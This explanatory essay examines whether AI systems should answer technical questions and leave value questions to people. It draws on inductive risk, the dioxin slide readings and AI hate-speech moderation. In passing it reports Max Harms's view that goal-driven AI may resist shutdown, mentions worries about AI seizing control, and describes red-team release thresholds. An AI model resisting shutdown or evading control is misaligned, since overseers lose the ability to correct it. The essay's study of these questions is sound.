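# Where to draw the line between value questions left to people and technical questions AI may settle

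## The proposal to leave value questions to people and technical questions to AI

One proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people have for them, is that a capable AI system should answer technical questions and hand value questions back to its principal, the person or body it acts for. A technical question is about the facts or about which means will reach a given end, such as how fast the cables of a bridge are rusting or which coating would slow the rust. The answer to a value question depends on what is worth wanting or how much one good counts against another, as when a town must choose between repairing the bridge and keeping its library open.

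The proposal builds on intent alignment, which alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that an AI system is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition covers only the system's motive, so an intent-aligned system can get its chemistry wrong or misunderstand the person it works for and still count as aligned. The definition alone also doesn't require the system to hand any decision back to that person. If someone tells an assistant to pick a restaurant, an aligned assistant picks one, even though the choice is a small question of taste. The proposal adds a presumption that people want to, or should, decide the larger value questions themselves.

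### Why hand value questions back

Part of the case concerns legitimacy, the standing to decide for others. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a list of personal opinions, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on alignment at OpenAI, writes that we should "let AIs follow the rules and leave it to humans to write the rules". He would also have people decide when to update the rules or break them. He calls the aim "robust reasonable compliance". The system follows its written rules, called a specification, exactly where they are clear. Where they are unclear, it does what ordinary people would find reasonable, much as a jury would, and it appeals to higher principles only to fill gaps.

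Barak compares such systems to doctors and lawyers, whom the public trusts partly because they follow a code of conduct even when they think breaking it would serve the greater good. His example of a breach is a June 2020 letter in which over 1,000 American health professionals supported protests against racism but did not extend the same tolerance to protests against stay-home orders. Barak thinks the signatories used their professional standing to support a political judgment, and he connects this with the later fall in trust in physicians and hospitals. He gives no evidence that would separate the letter's effect from that of other events in the pandemic, but the comparison with professional codes doesn't depend on that connection.

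Barak also doubts that expertise carries over to moral questions. He cites William Buckley's remark that he would sooner be governed by the first 2,000 people in the Boston phone book than by the Harvard faculty, and adds that in his time at Harvard he has seen no sign that ethicists judge better than computer scientists. This is a reason to keep value questions away from experts, human or artificial. It fits a little awkwardly with the rest of his proposal, because a system that fills gaps by simulating a jury of ordinary people is answering some value questions itself.

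Moral disagreement is another reason to leave value questions to people. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) how to avoid a situation where "some people simply impose their views on others". He argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral theory to put into machines. Researchers are still far from an agreed target. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found the definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow". They defined it as an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. A system that returns value questions to people need not choose among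 those groups, but its principal may well belong to one of them, so returning the questions moves the disagreement without resolving it.

Another reason to leave value questions to people is the danger of building the wrong values into a powerful system. Seth Herd, in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, compares two targets for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Value alignment would give an autonomous system values close enough to humanity's. What Herd calls personal intent alignment would make it follow the instructions or wishes of particular people. He thinks value alignment would be the better outcome if anyone could achieve it, but a designer who tries and fails has built a machine that acts on the wrong values. A system that follows instructions, even approximately, lets the people it answers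 to ask about its goals, order it to stop and retrain it, so they don't have to get everything right on the first try. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he adds that the approach "doesn't require solving ethics" before launch. Herd says the advantage is greater when AI improves slowly and continuously, since people need time to correct an error before it leads to disaster.

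Max Harms, another alignment researcher, goes further. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he proposed training AI to have deference to human control as its only objective, with no moral values. He argued that a goal like making the world good gives a system reasons to resist shutdown, and that the rest of alignment might follow if a system has no such goals.

### Who doubts it

Barak, who defends the proposal, concedes its main drawback: it rules out an AI that would act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm, or like John Brown, the militant American abolitionist whose cause had only minority support in his day. He calls this a tradeoff worth making. Five months later, in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he discussed at more length what a government could do with an endless supply of intelligent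 and obedient agents, none of whom would ever leak to the press about illegal spying. His remedies are to keep people in high-stakes posts and to require the AI systems that governments use to put the constitution and other laws first. The second remedy is sensible, but it departs from pure deference because it ranks one set of settled values above the wishes of the official using the system.

Herd describes the same drawback more bluntly, saying that intent alignment "leaves fallible, selfish humans in charge of AGI systems". Some critics reject intent alignment for this reason. The essay *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI should align with values that a society has determined democratically, and that solving intent alignment first might even raise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. *Toward a Theory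 of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) contains a different complaint, that alignment researchers hardly address the question of "whose values" and that their narrow technical focus helps developers evade accountability.

Others want something in between. *The importance of AI character*, by William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, describes a debate, started partly by developers' published rules for their models, over whether AI systems should be "obedient" or "ethical". MacAskill told Wiblin that he favours giving AI prosocial drives without promoting any particular moral view, and that such systems could help users reflect on their own values. Help with reflection is hard to place on either side of the proposed line, because a good question can change what someone decides to care about.

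### Hume's gap

The proposal builds on David Hume's observation in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that writers on morals pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. For example, "you ought not to drink from this well" doesn't follow from "this well contains arsenic" without a further premise, such as that you ought to protect your health, and that premise is itself an "ought". Philosophers have looked for exceptions. John Searle argued that if Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. The usual reply is that the argument relies on an unstated premise, that people ought to keep their promises. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works.

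The fact-value distinction is broader than Hume's gap, which concerns which conclusions follow from which premises. It sorts statements into those that describe the world and those that evaluate it. In 1917 the German sociologist Max Weber drew a division of labour from this distinction, arguing that science can establish facts and logical relations but cannot establish how anyone should act in a political community. The proposal is close to Weber's view, with AI in place of science.

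If Hume was right that facts alone can't establish an "ought", then no amount of measurement settles a value question by itself, and knowing more facts than anyone doesn't give an AI system the authority to choose goals. But it doesn't follow that people must supply the missing "ought". An AI system could supply one too, perhaps a better one, and there could still be correct answers in ethics. The case for leaving value questions to people also needs the reasons about legitimacy, disagreement and danger, which concern power and trust more than logic.

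What people value is a matter of fact, which complicates the proposal because an AI system may become very good at finding it out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative problem of what the target of alignment should be from the epistemic problem of what people want, and both from the dynamic problem that the target changes over time. A system that could predict its principal's answer to a value question might not ask. Gabriel objects that people can be mistaken in what they do and believe, so a perfect record of their choices would still not show what they ought to choose. Being asked may also lead someone to reconsider, which a prediction from past behaviour would miss.

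### Can researchers solve the technical part first?

Alignment research has the same split. Gabriel distinguishes a technical part, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it should, from a normative part, which values to encode. He examines what he calls the "simple thesis", that researchers can solve the technical part in a way that lets anyone "load" whatever values they like later. Some people who hold this thesis also tacitly assume that the normative part can be left until later.

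Gabriel doubts the simple thesis, because the way engineers build a system may limit the values it can take. He considers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This closely resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number. It fits less well with a theory on which people need only enough of certain goods. Rights fit worse still, since they rule out doing certain things to a person whatever the total gain, and it may be hard to guarantee that an optimiser will respect them. Theories in the tradition of Kant require an agent to understand what a reason is, which in 2020 was beyond most systems. That last point is dated now that language models can follow and discuss long written rules. The worry about rights is less dated, because developers still use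 reward to train those models. Gabriel keeps the simple thesis as a design goal, that AI should be compatible with a wide range of values, and says that researchers may need to work for it deliberately.

Gabriel also argues that the normative question "simply returns in different guises" in methods that seem to avoid choosing values. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it, but somebody must still decide whose behaviour it observes and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical or unreasonable. If a system imitates a moral expert instead, somebody must decide who the expert is.

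Researchers still use the two-part division. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, treats value alignment as having a normative and a technical dimension. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that labelling a dimension "normative" provides "no framework for deciding which values ought to guide AI systems". The technical dimension may also depend on values. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, give the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. Researchers concerned about misinformation want fewer of them. Researchers concerned that a future AI might seize control may object to reducing them without special safeguards, because the improvement makes the system more competent.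 Whether the change counts as progress in alignment depends partly on which threat is real, a factual matter, and partly on what each group cares about, but the word "alignment" obscures the difference between their priorities.

### Is this water safe to drink?

Suppose a family moves into a house with its own well and asks an AI system that question. It sounds factual, and much of it is.

A laboratory can test a sample to measure how much lead, arsenic or bacteria the water contains. Laboratories make errors, but the amounts in the water don't depend on anyone's preferences.

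The effect of that amount on a human body is a question of dose-response, the relation between how much of a substance people take in and how much harm follows. Toxicologists often have to extrapolate down to small doses from data on animals or on people who took in far more. The answer may be very uncertain, but the question is still factual.

How much risk to tolerate is a value question. A filter costs money, and bottled water is a nuisance to carry. Two families with identical wells and laboratory reports could reasonably decide differently without either being wrong about the water. The household may also include a baby, who bears the risk but has no say in the decision.

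Finally, the word "safe" combines all of this. Someone who answers "yes, it's safe" has reported a measurement, relied on a dose-response estimate and applied some level of tolerated risk, though the sentence appears to describe only the water. The speaker has usually taken the tolerated risk from an official limit. Whether the water meets that limit is a technical question, but a regulator had to weigh health against cost to set it, and the family might weigh them differently. An AI system that followed the proposal strictly would say what the well contains, what that is likely to do and where the official limit lies, and would leave the family to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Many families would find this exasperating, because they wanted a yes or a no and judging for themselves takes attention that people don't always have.

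Philosophers contest the split between value questions and technical questions on three grounds. The first is inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. According to this argument, a toxicologist who declares a dose harmless must first decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. The second is the argument that thick concepts, such as "cruel" or "safe", describe and evaluate at once, and that nobody can remove the evaluation and leave a neutral description that picks out the same things. The third is fact-value entanglement, the claim that some judgments cannot be split into a factual part and an evaluative part.

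Sometimes a disagreement about how much weight to give a concern such as risk doesn't affect the decision. A switching value is the value of a disputed weight at which the recommended choice changes. Suppose a family is deciding whether to buy a filter that is worth buying only for someone who tolerates almost no risk. If nobody in the family is nearly that cautious, the AI can recommend against buying it without settling how cautious the family should be.

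Philosophers dispute the distinction between value questions and technical questions, but it has clear cases at both ends. "How much lead is in this sample?" is a technical question on any sensible account, and "Should the town replace its pipes or hire another teacher?" is a value question, however many facts bear on it. The cases in between are harder to classify, and this is a bigger problem for an AI system than for a philosopher, because the system often has to classify a question before anyone else looks at it. If it mistakes a value question for a technical one, it settles the question without saying so, perhaps for a great many people at once. The opposite mistake leaves people arguing over a question whose answer they could have looked up.

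The ten cases that follow come from that middle. In each, somebody had to draw the line in practice, and others have disputed where it fell. They include judgments about single items, such as a slide of rat liver or a hateful post, and numbers that look technical but have large consequences, such as the discount rate in climate economics or the threshold for prescribing a statin. They also cover courts, central banks, and AI agents with incomplete instructions. Several have nothing to do with AI, because toxicologists, economists and judges have been arguing over this line for much longer than AI developers have. Because the selection leaves out questions that everyone agrees are technical, the ten can show how the line fails but not how often.

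## Dioxin and the rat liver slides

The first case is about counting the rats in an experiment that had liver tumours, which sounds like an entirely technical question. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term cancer study of dioxin, a highly toxic compound. They had given rats a daily dose for two years, close to the animals' natural lifespan, and then examined their organs. Regulators later relied on the study to set limits for dioxin in the environment. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 and 1990 and got different numbers each time.

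The philosopher Heather Douglas compares the three readings in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Robert Squire did the 1980 reading for the US Environmental Protection Agency. A contractor assembled seven pathologists for the 1990 reading at the paper industry's request. Nobody repeated the experiment, so only the classification of the slides changed. The table gives the number of rats with liver tumours, benign or malignant, at each dose. Doses are in nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight per day.

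| Dose | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the 10-nanogram dose, the 1980 reading has three times as many rats with tumours as the 1990 reading. But in all three readings, rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than the control group, and rats on the lowest dose had no more than the controls. The readings differ on the size of the effect. After subtracting the control group's rate, the excess at 10 nanograms was about 30 percentage points in 1978, 35 in 1980 and 16 in 1990. The 1990 reading led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation.

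The regulator's reading found the highest rates and the industry's the lowest, but Douglas doesn't establish that the differences came from who commissioned each reading. Part of the gap may instead come from new categories for abnormal rat livers, which pathologists had adopted in the mid-1980s. Even with the new categories, the seven pathologists classified slides differently and resorted to majority voting. The article that reported the vote counted it as a consensus when at least four of the seven agreed.

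A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer than it is and may lead to weaker limits and more illness, while one who calls them all cancerous will raise false alarms, and industry may pay for limits that protect nobody. The usual safeguard is blinding, which hides from the pathologist which slides came from dosed animals. If a pathologist's errors fall evenly on dosed and undosed rats, the difference between the groups stays roughly the same.

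Blinding couldn't work fully because dioxin had also visibly poisoned the livers at the two higher doses, so a pathologist could tell from the slide that the rat had received a large dose. Those groups also contained most of the borderline cases. Douglas concludes that the pathologists could foresee the consequences of an error in either direction. She doesn't show that any of them deliberately favored one diagnosis, but her argument doesn't depend on that, because a habit of resolving doubtful slides one way has the same consequences whether or not anyone thinks about them.

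### Is there a safe dose?

The experiment left open whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. Toxicologists generally assume that every poison has a harmless dose. Cancer researchers had learned from studying radiation that one damaged cell can start a tumour, which suggests that no dose is entirely safe. Dioxin fits neither model neatly, because it seems to promote the growth of tumours that something else has started, without damaging DNA itself.

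In the 1990 reading of the slides, 8 of the 9 livers with tumours at 10 nanograms showed signs of acute poisoning, as did all 18 at 100 nanograms. If the poisoning killed liver cells and the rapid regrowth caused the tumours, then a dose too small to poison the liver should cause no tumours either. But a group of 50 rats is too small to detect one extra cancer per hundred animals, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. There was also evidence that dioxin promotes tumours in other organs, which the liver explanation doesn't cover.

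Countries that assumed a safe dose set their limits about a hundred times higher than countries such as the United States, which extrapolated the risk down to zero dose and then picked a tolerable lifetime risk of one in a million. The three readings of the slides gave excesses at 10 nanograms that differed by at most a little over a factor of two. The assumption about low doses therefore probably affected the limits far more than the choice of reading did, although it looks more like ordinary biology than a vote among pathologists does.

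### The argument from inductive risk

In the second half of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science held the value-free ideal, the view that moral, social or political values should play no part in judging whether a scientific claim is supported. Its defenders accept that these values affect which problems scientists study, what they may do to human subjects and how society uses the results. They also accept epistemic values, such as accuracy and explanatory power, which serve the pursuit of knowledge.

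In *Inductive risk* (2022), Markus Dressel identifies two worries behind the ideal of value-free science. One is that scientists who put their own values into their findings narrow other people's choices without consent. The other is wishful thinking, in which scientists believe something because they want it to be true. Both worries apply directly to an AI system that advises many people.

Inductive risk underlies one of the main arguments against the ideal. C. West Churchman made a version of the argument in 1948, and the best-known statement is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner starts from the premise that scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on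 how bad a mistake would be, and that is a moral matter. Someone checking that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand much more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic detonation, that the chain reaction would not run out of control, and whether anyone had asked them in those terms.

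Carl Hempel, who coined the term "inductive risk" in 1965, noted that a scientist can accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. He thought that values have no bearing on whether evidence supports a hypothesis. The expense of banning dioxin, for instance, is not evidence that dioxin is harmless. But he argued that nobody can write a rule for when to accept a hypothesis without deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. If no practical action depends on the hypothesis, scientists have to base those judgements on the goals of science, such as reliable and systematic knowledge.

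Hempel applied this only to the final step of accepting a theory. Douglas extends it to earlier steps, where a scientist can also be wrong in ways that hurt people. When they choose a method, toxicologists set a level of statistical significance, which fixes how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats must be before they attribute it to the chemical. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Only a better experiment reduces both, and a two-year study with 200 rats already cost roughly $3 million. Scientists then describe the data, as with the borderline slides, and interpret it, as with the safe dose. Douglas argues that at each step someone has to decide which errors are more acceptable.

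Douglas limits her claim in two ways. Values matter only where error is a real possibility and would affect something outside the research, so a physicist studying the coherence of atom beams can ignore them. Their role is also indirect, because they help decide how much evidence to require but never count as evidence. This second limit is a reason to doubt that her argument defeats the value-free ideal. *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2022) points out that both sides of the debate assume that moral and political values have no proper role in determining what the evidence is. This shared assumption supports the plan of leaving value questions to people. If it holds, how well the evidence supports a claim remains a technical question, and people need to supply only the standard the evidence has to meet.

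### Calculating how much evidence to require

A short calculation turns the relative harms of the two errors into a standard of evidence. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, of the hypothesis that a certain dose of dioxin causes tumours. If an agency accepts the hypothesis when it is false, it raises a false alarm, with a harm C1 such as needless regulation. If it rejects the hypothesis when it is true, it misses a danger, with a harm C2 such as avoidable cancers. C1 and C2 measure how much worse each error is than the right decision.

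Accepting is a mistake only if the hypothesis is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Rejecting is a mistake only if the hypothesis is true, so its expected cost is p × C2. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2,

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the agency should accept the hypothesis once it is more than 50 percent probable. The threshold falls to 10 percent if a miss is nine times worse, and rises to 90 percent if a false alarm is nine times worse. Someone who claims to ignore how bad each error is and go with whatever is more likely is in effect judging the two errors equally bad.

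*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour before its developer releases it. The rule is to release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L, where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If a regulator sets L at 100, the odds must be at most 1 to 100, a probability just under 1 percent, which agrees with the formula above.

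Suppose this regulator starts out thinking the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and the testers find no failures. If an unsafe model would fail about once in a hundred trials, the regulator needs at least 915 trials. If it would fail once in ten thousand, the regulator needs at least 92,097, which is beyond existing practice. The figure of 100 is a value judgement, but the failure rate is a matter of fact, though nobody knows it in advance.

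The formula makes the value judgement easy to see but also simplifies it. The people who pay for needless regulation are often not the people who get cancer, and a single ratio doesn't show this. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, add that putting human health, economic output and the state of an ecosystem on one scale also requires simplifying assumptions. They were replying to Brian MacGillivray, who had objected that philosophers describe regulation too crudely, as a trade of health against money. They concede this but argue that complicated effects leave more room for error and so increase inductive risk.

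### Can scientists leave the judgement to others?

The most direct reply to Rudner rejects his first premise. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey argues that accepting and rejecting hypotheses isn't a scientist's job. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children should demand more confidence in the batch than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. A single verdict of safe or unsafe can't suit both, and applying the stricter standard to everyone would be wrong for the monkeys. Jeffrey would have the scientist give both the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it. Under the proposal, an AI system would do nearly the same.

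Rudner had anticipated the move. He wrote that reporting a probability of 80 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 80 percent, which itself requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal. Taken literally, Rudner's objection seems too strong, because someone can offer odds of four to one on a bet without first accepting a theory about their own confidence.

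Hicks and colleagues put the objection better. An analyst who works out a probability has to decide how many possible sources of error to consider and how precise a number to state. More caution makes the answer less likely to mislead but also less useful. Before a toxicologist can report an 80 percent probability that a dose causes tumours, somebody has to classify the slides and choose a model for low doses. The doctor and the vet can't undo those choices by applying their own standards to the final figure.

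Katie Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion with a different argument, based on the form in which advisers must communicate their results. For example, an adviser with only a vague sense of a probability may have to choose between "likely" and "very likely" in a report, and rounding up has different consequences for readers than rounding down. A similar choice arises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model might manage with a less faithful explanation, so the ideal precision depends on the interpreter's goals.

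Isaac Levi, another early critic, thought scientists could still accept hypotheses but, Douglas reports, wanted only epistemic values to guide them. That position is coherent. Dressel imagines an ideal scientist who weighs benefits to science against consequences outside it, and argues that this scientist could give the outside consequences no weight. He adds that ignoring a consequence differs from approving of it, just as a funding agency may disregard what a rejection does to an applicant's career without wishing the applicant harm. He concludes that inductive risk doesn't show that scientists must make moral judgements, though it makes a better case that they sometimes should.

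The dioxin slides are a good test of Levi's view. A pathologist who followed it might try to classify as many slides correctly as possible, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. That would be reasonable for a textbook but is harder to defend when regulators are about to use the counts to set limits. Douglas argues that people take what scientists affirm as authoritative, and that a scientist who can foresee the damage a mistake would do is as responsible for it as anyone else would be.

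Her answer raises the question of whose values the pathologist should use. MacGillivray asked what authority scientists have to judge which social consequences are worse. Hicks and colleagues reply that the values could come from elected representatives, or from the legal mandate of the agency that will use the results, rather than from the scientist. An agency could likewise give an AI system a ratio in advance for weighing false positives against false negatives, and the system could then make thousands of borderline classifications without inventing its own.

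Gregor Betz, a philosopher who defends the value-free ideal, recommends that scientists hedge by weakening a claim until practically no doubt about it remains, for example by giving a range or stating the assumption it depends on. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how uncertain its findings are. For dioxin, a hedged report might say that a certain level is safe if dioxin has a harmless dose, and give a much lower level if it doesn't.

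This would have been better than a single number, because regulators could have seen the disputed assumption and decided how to deal with it. But hedging has drawbacks too. Three readings of the slides and two models for low doses already make six combinations, and each further doubtful choice multiplies them, so someone has to decide which to leave out. A claim can also become too cautious to be useful. If a regulator waits for something firmer, the existing limit stays in place, which favours whoever benefits from it. Hicks and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a tension between saying something informative and avoiding error, and argue that no formal method settles how far to go in either direction.

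### Would a calibrated AI rescue Jeffrey's reply?

In 1956 Jeffrey had no satisfactory theory for assigning probabilities to hypotheses and no practical way to produce them at scale. A capable AI system might remove much of the practical difficulty. Suppose a system reads the liver slides and is calibrated, so that about 30 percent of the slides it rates 30 percent likely to show a tumour do show one, and likewise for every other percentage. Adding up the probabilities for fifty slides then gives the expected number of tumours in the group, and no one has to vote on the slides or settle borderline cases. Agencies that weigh the two errors differently could all use the same figures.

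This depends on how developers train the system, which involves adjusting a model to reduce a numerical penalty called a loss. In the exact sense given in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a loss is free of preferences if the model does best by reporting its actual probability estimate. Suppose developers instead use a common weighted loss that counts a missed tumour nine times as much as a false alarm. A model that estimates a 10 percent probability then does best by reporting 50 percent. An agency that applied its own nine-to-one ratio to the reported figure would count the same concern twice, and would treat slides as tumours when the model's actual estimate was just over 1 percent.

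*Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes how building people's preferences into the loss can also distort what training rewards the model for learning. Correcting the reported numbers afterwards may therefore not be enough. Both papers give some support to Jeffrey's division of labour, in which probabilities come first and preferences later.

Calibration, however, is a weaker property than it sounds. In the 1990 reading, 18 percent of the rats on the 10-nanogram dose had tumours, so a system that gave a probability of 18 percent for every slide in that group would be perfectly calibrated for the group but wouldn't help anyone judge a particular liver. Better systems separate the slides more sharply, but they still need correct answers to learn from, and for the rat livers the available answers are the pathologists' own classifications. A system calibrated to the 1980 reading would predict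 27 tumours in the 10-nanogram group, while one calibrated to the 1990 vote would predict nine. Part of the disagreement is about where the category "tumour" ends, which a more accurate view of the cells doesn't settle. Developers who pick one set of labels make that choice for the pathologists before the system reports any probability.

At low doses there is hardly anything to calibrate against, because nobody can observe one extra cancer in a hundred thousand people and trace it to dioxin. A system might learn from how other chemicals turned out, but it would first need to decide which ones resemble dioxin, and experts disagree about where dioxin falls between ordinary poisons and radiation. The evidence may support only a range of probabilities. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) includes the argument that when evidence can't settle what a policy would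 do, nobody can choose a policy without bringing in values. The formula needs a single p, so it can't use a range. An agency could plan for the worst case within the range, but Jeffrey considered that rule extremely pessimistic when applied to every decision, and he knew of no account of when it is appropriate.

Somebody must also accept the hypothesis that the system is calibrated. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the inductive risk of drawing conclusions from machine-learning tests, using the example of a challenge to predict people's life outcomes, in which the models did poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may pass up better-targeted policies, and if they wrongly conclude that life outcomes are easy to predict, governments may rely on algorithms that fail the people they are supposed to help. How many test cases an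 agency should demand before it trusts an AI's probabilities likewise depends on how bad it would be to trust an overconfident system, as the red-teaming figures show. Rudner's objection seems stronger here than it did against Jeffrey's scientist, because thousands of decisions may depend on a single judgement that the system is reliable.

An AI system doesn't have to leave every one of these choices to a person. It could run the analysis under each reading of the slides and each model for low doses, and see which choices change the result. The finding that 10 nanograms a day gives female rats more liver tumours holds in all three readings, so a regulator who only needs to know that much doesn't have to decide between the pathologists. But the permitted level for people changes by a factor of about a hundred depending on the assumption about low doses. If the system reported only the final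 limit, the regulator wouldn't know that it depended on a choice.

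## Deciding which posts are hateful

Pathologists who disagree about what counts as a tumour are disagreeing about tissue. People who label social media posts as hateful have an extra difficulty, because calling a post hateful describes it as hostile to people over the group they belong to, and also criticises it. It would be odd to say "that post is hateful, and there's nothing wrong with it", and people who agree with a post often deny that it is hateful.

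Companies use hate-speech labels to decide which posts to remove, and researchers use them to estimate how much abuse different groups receive. Both now use large language models for much of the labelling because there are too many posts for people to read.

The automated systems often score the same sentence differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven of them on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, usually followed by a call to harm or exclude the group. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for a moderation tool from the French company Mistral. For sentences about "woke people", scores ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.943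 for Mistral's. The systems were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class or interest groups.

These gaps may overstate the disagreement. Some scores measure a system's confidence that a text contains prohibited speech, while others measure how hateful or toxic the text is, so two systems could rank posts in the same order and still give very different numbers. Fasching and Lelkes also gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to see what each would treat as hateful by default. Developers have since released much newer models.

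A definition might settle part of the disagreement over "woke people". Many definitions of hate speech cover attacks on people for their race, religion or sex but not for their political opinions, and a company can write down which groups count. Philosophers disagree about whether a definition could settle the rest.

### Words that describe and condemn

Bernard Williams popularised the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples include treachery, brutality and courage. The facts limit where such a concept applies, so nobody can sensibly call a firefighter a coward for running into a burning house. But applying one usually also gives a reason to admire, avoid or condemn something. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "right", express an evaluation but describe very little. "Safe", in the question about well water, is a milder thick concept than "hateful".

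In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam used thick concepts to argue that judgements don't divide neatly into factual and evaluative ones. If a parent says that a child's teacher is very cruel, the parent is both describing the teacher and criticizing him, without needing to add that he is a bad teacher. A historian can use the same word to explain events, for example by writing that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion.

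Putnam argued that one can't separate the factual part of "cruel" from the evaluative part by replacing the word with "causing deep suffering", because that phrase picks out the wrong acts. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. A person who deliberately corrupts a gifted youngster to stop them from developing their talent may be very cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. To find a description that fits, one has to keep asking which acts deserve the criticism. This is what Putnam meant by the entanglement of fact and value.

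His conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He accepted that people can usefully distinguish facts from values for particular purposes, and rejected only the idea that every judgement is either factual or evaluative. Even if he is right about cruelty, the amount of lead in a water sample can still be a technical question.

### Can anyone split the word in two?

R. M. Hare's view best suits the proposal to leave value questions to people. He argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that words such as "courageous" have separate descriptive and evaluative meanings, so someone who rejects the evaluation can still describe the same acts in neutral terms. He compared this with ethnic slurs, since a speaker who doesn't share the contempt can refer to the same people by a neutral name.

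If Hare is right, a company could define "category 4" as posts that attack people because of their race, religion, sex or another listed characteristic. An AI system could find the category 4 posts without condemning anything, and people would decide whether to remove them.

John McDowell, in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), doubted that anyone can always separate the parts in this way. He imagined an outsider who wants to use a community's thick word correctly without trying to understand why its members admire or deplore the things they apply it to. The outsider could memorise past cases, but if those cases have nothing in common except the reason people care about them, the outsider couldn't tell which new cases the word covers. McDowell thought the outsider must understand the community's concern but need not share it.

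Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it about themselves with affection or defiance, so a rule that bans the word catches posts that nobody in the group finds hateful. A company could add an exception for members of the group, but some of them use the word to insult each other, and outsiders can pretend to belong. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared AI moderation with human labels for three slurs and found that one system, Omni-Moderation, often gave high harassment and hate scores to posts that were probably reclaimed uses. The paper warns that the scores and labels aren't directly comparable, because the labels separate reclaimed from derogatory uses and the scores measure something broader.

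On McDowell's view, whoever applies a written definition of "hateful" has to keep judging what the word is for, so a company that hands the labelling to an AI system also hands over some of the evaluation. The system might do this well. Unlike an outsider with a list of cases, language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people condemn, excuse and argue with each other. But if a model grasps the point of the word, it is making the kind of judgement that the proposal reserves for people.

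Simon Blackburn replied to McDowell that if a word expresses a reaction, it isn't surprising that the things it applies to share no other pattern. Funny things have little in common except that they amuse people, and this doesn't show that amusement is part of the facts. Blackburn thought speakers could add the attitude to an ordinary description, much as someone can say "fat" neutrally or with a sneer.

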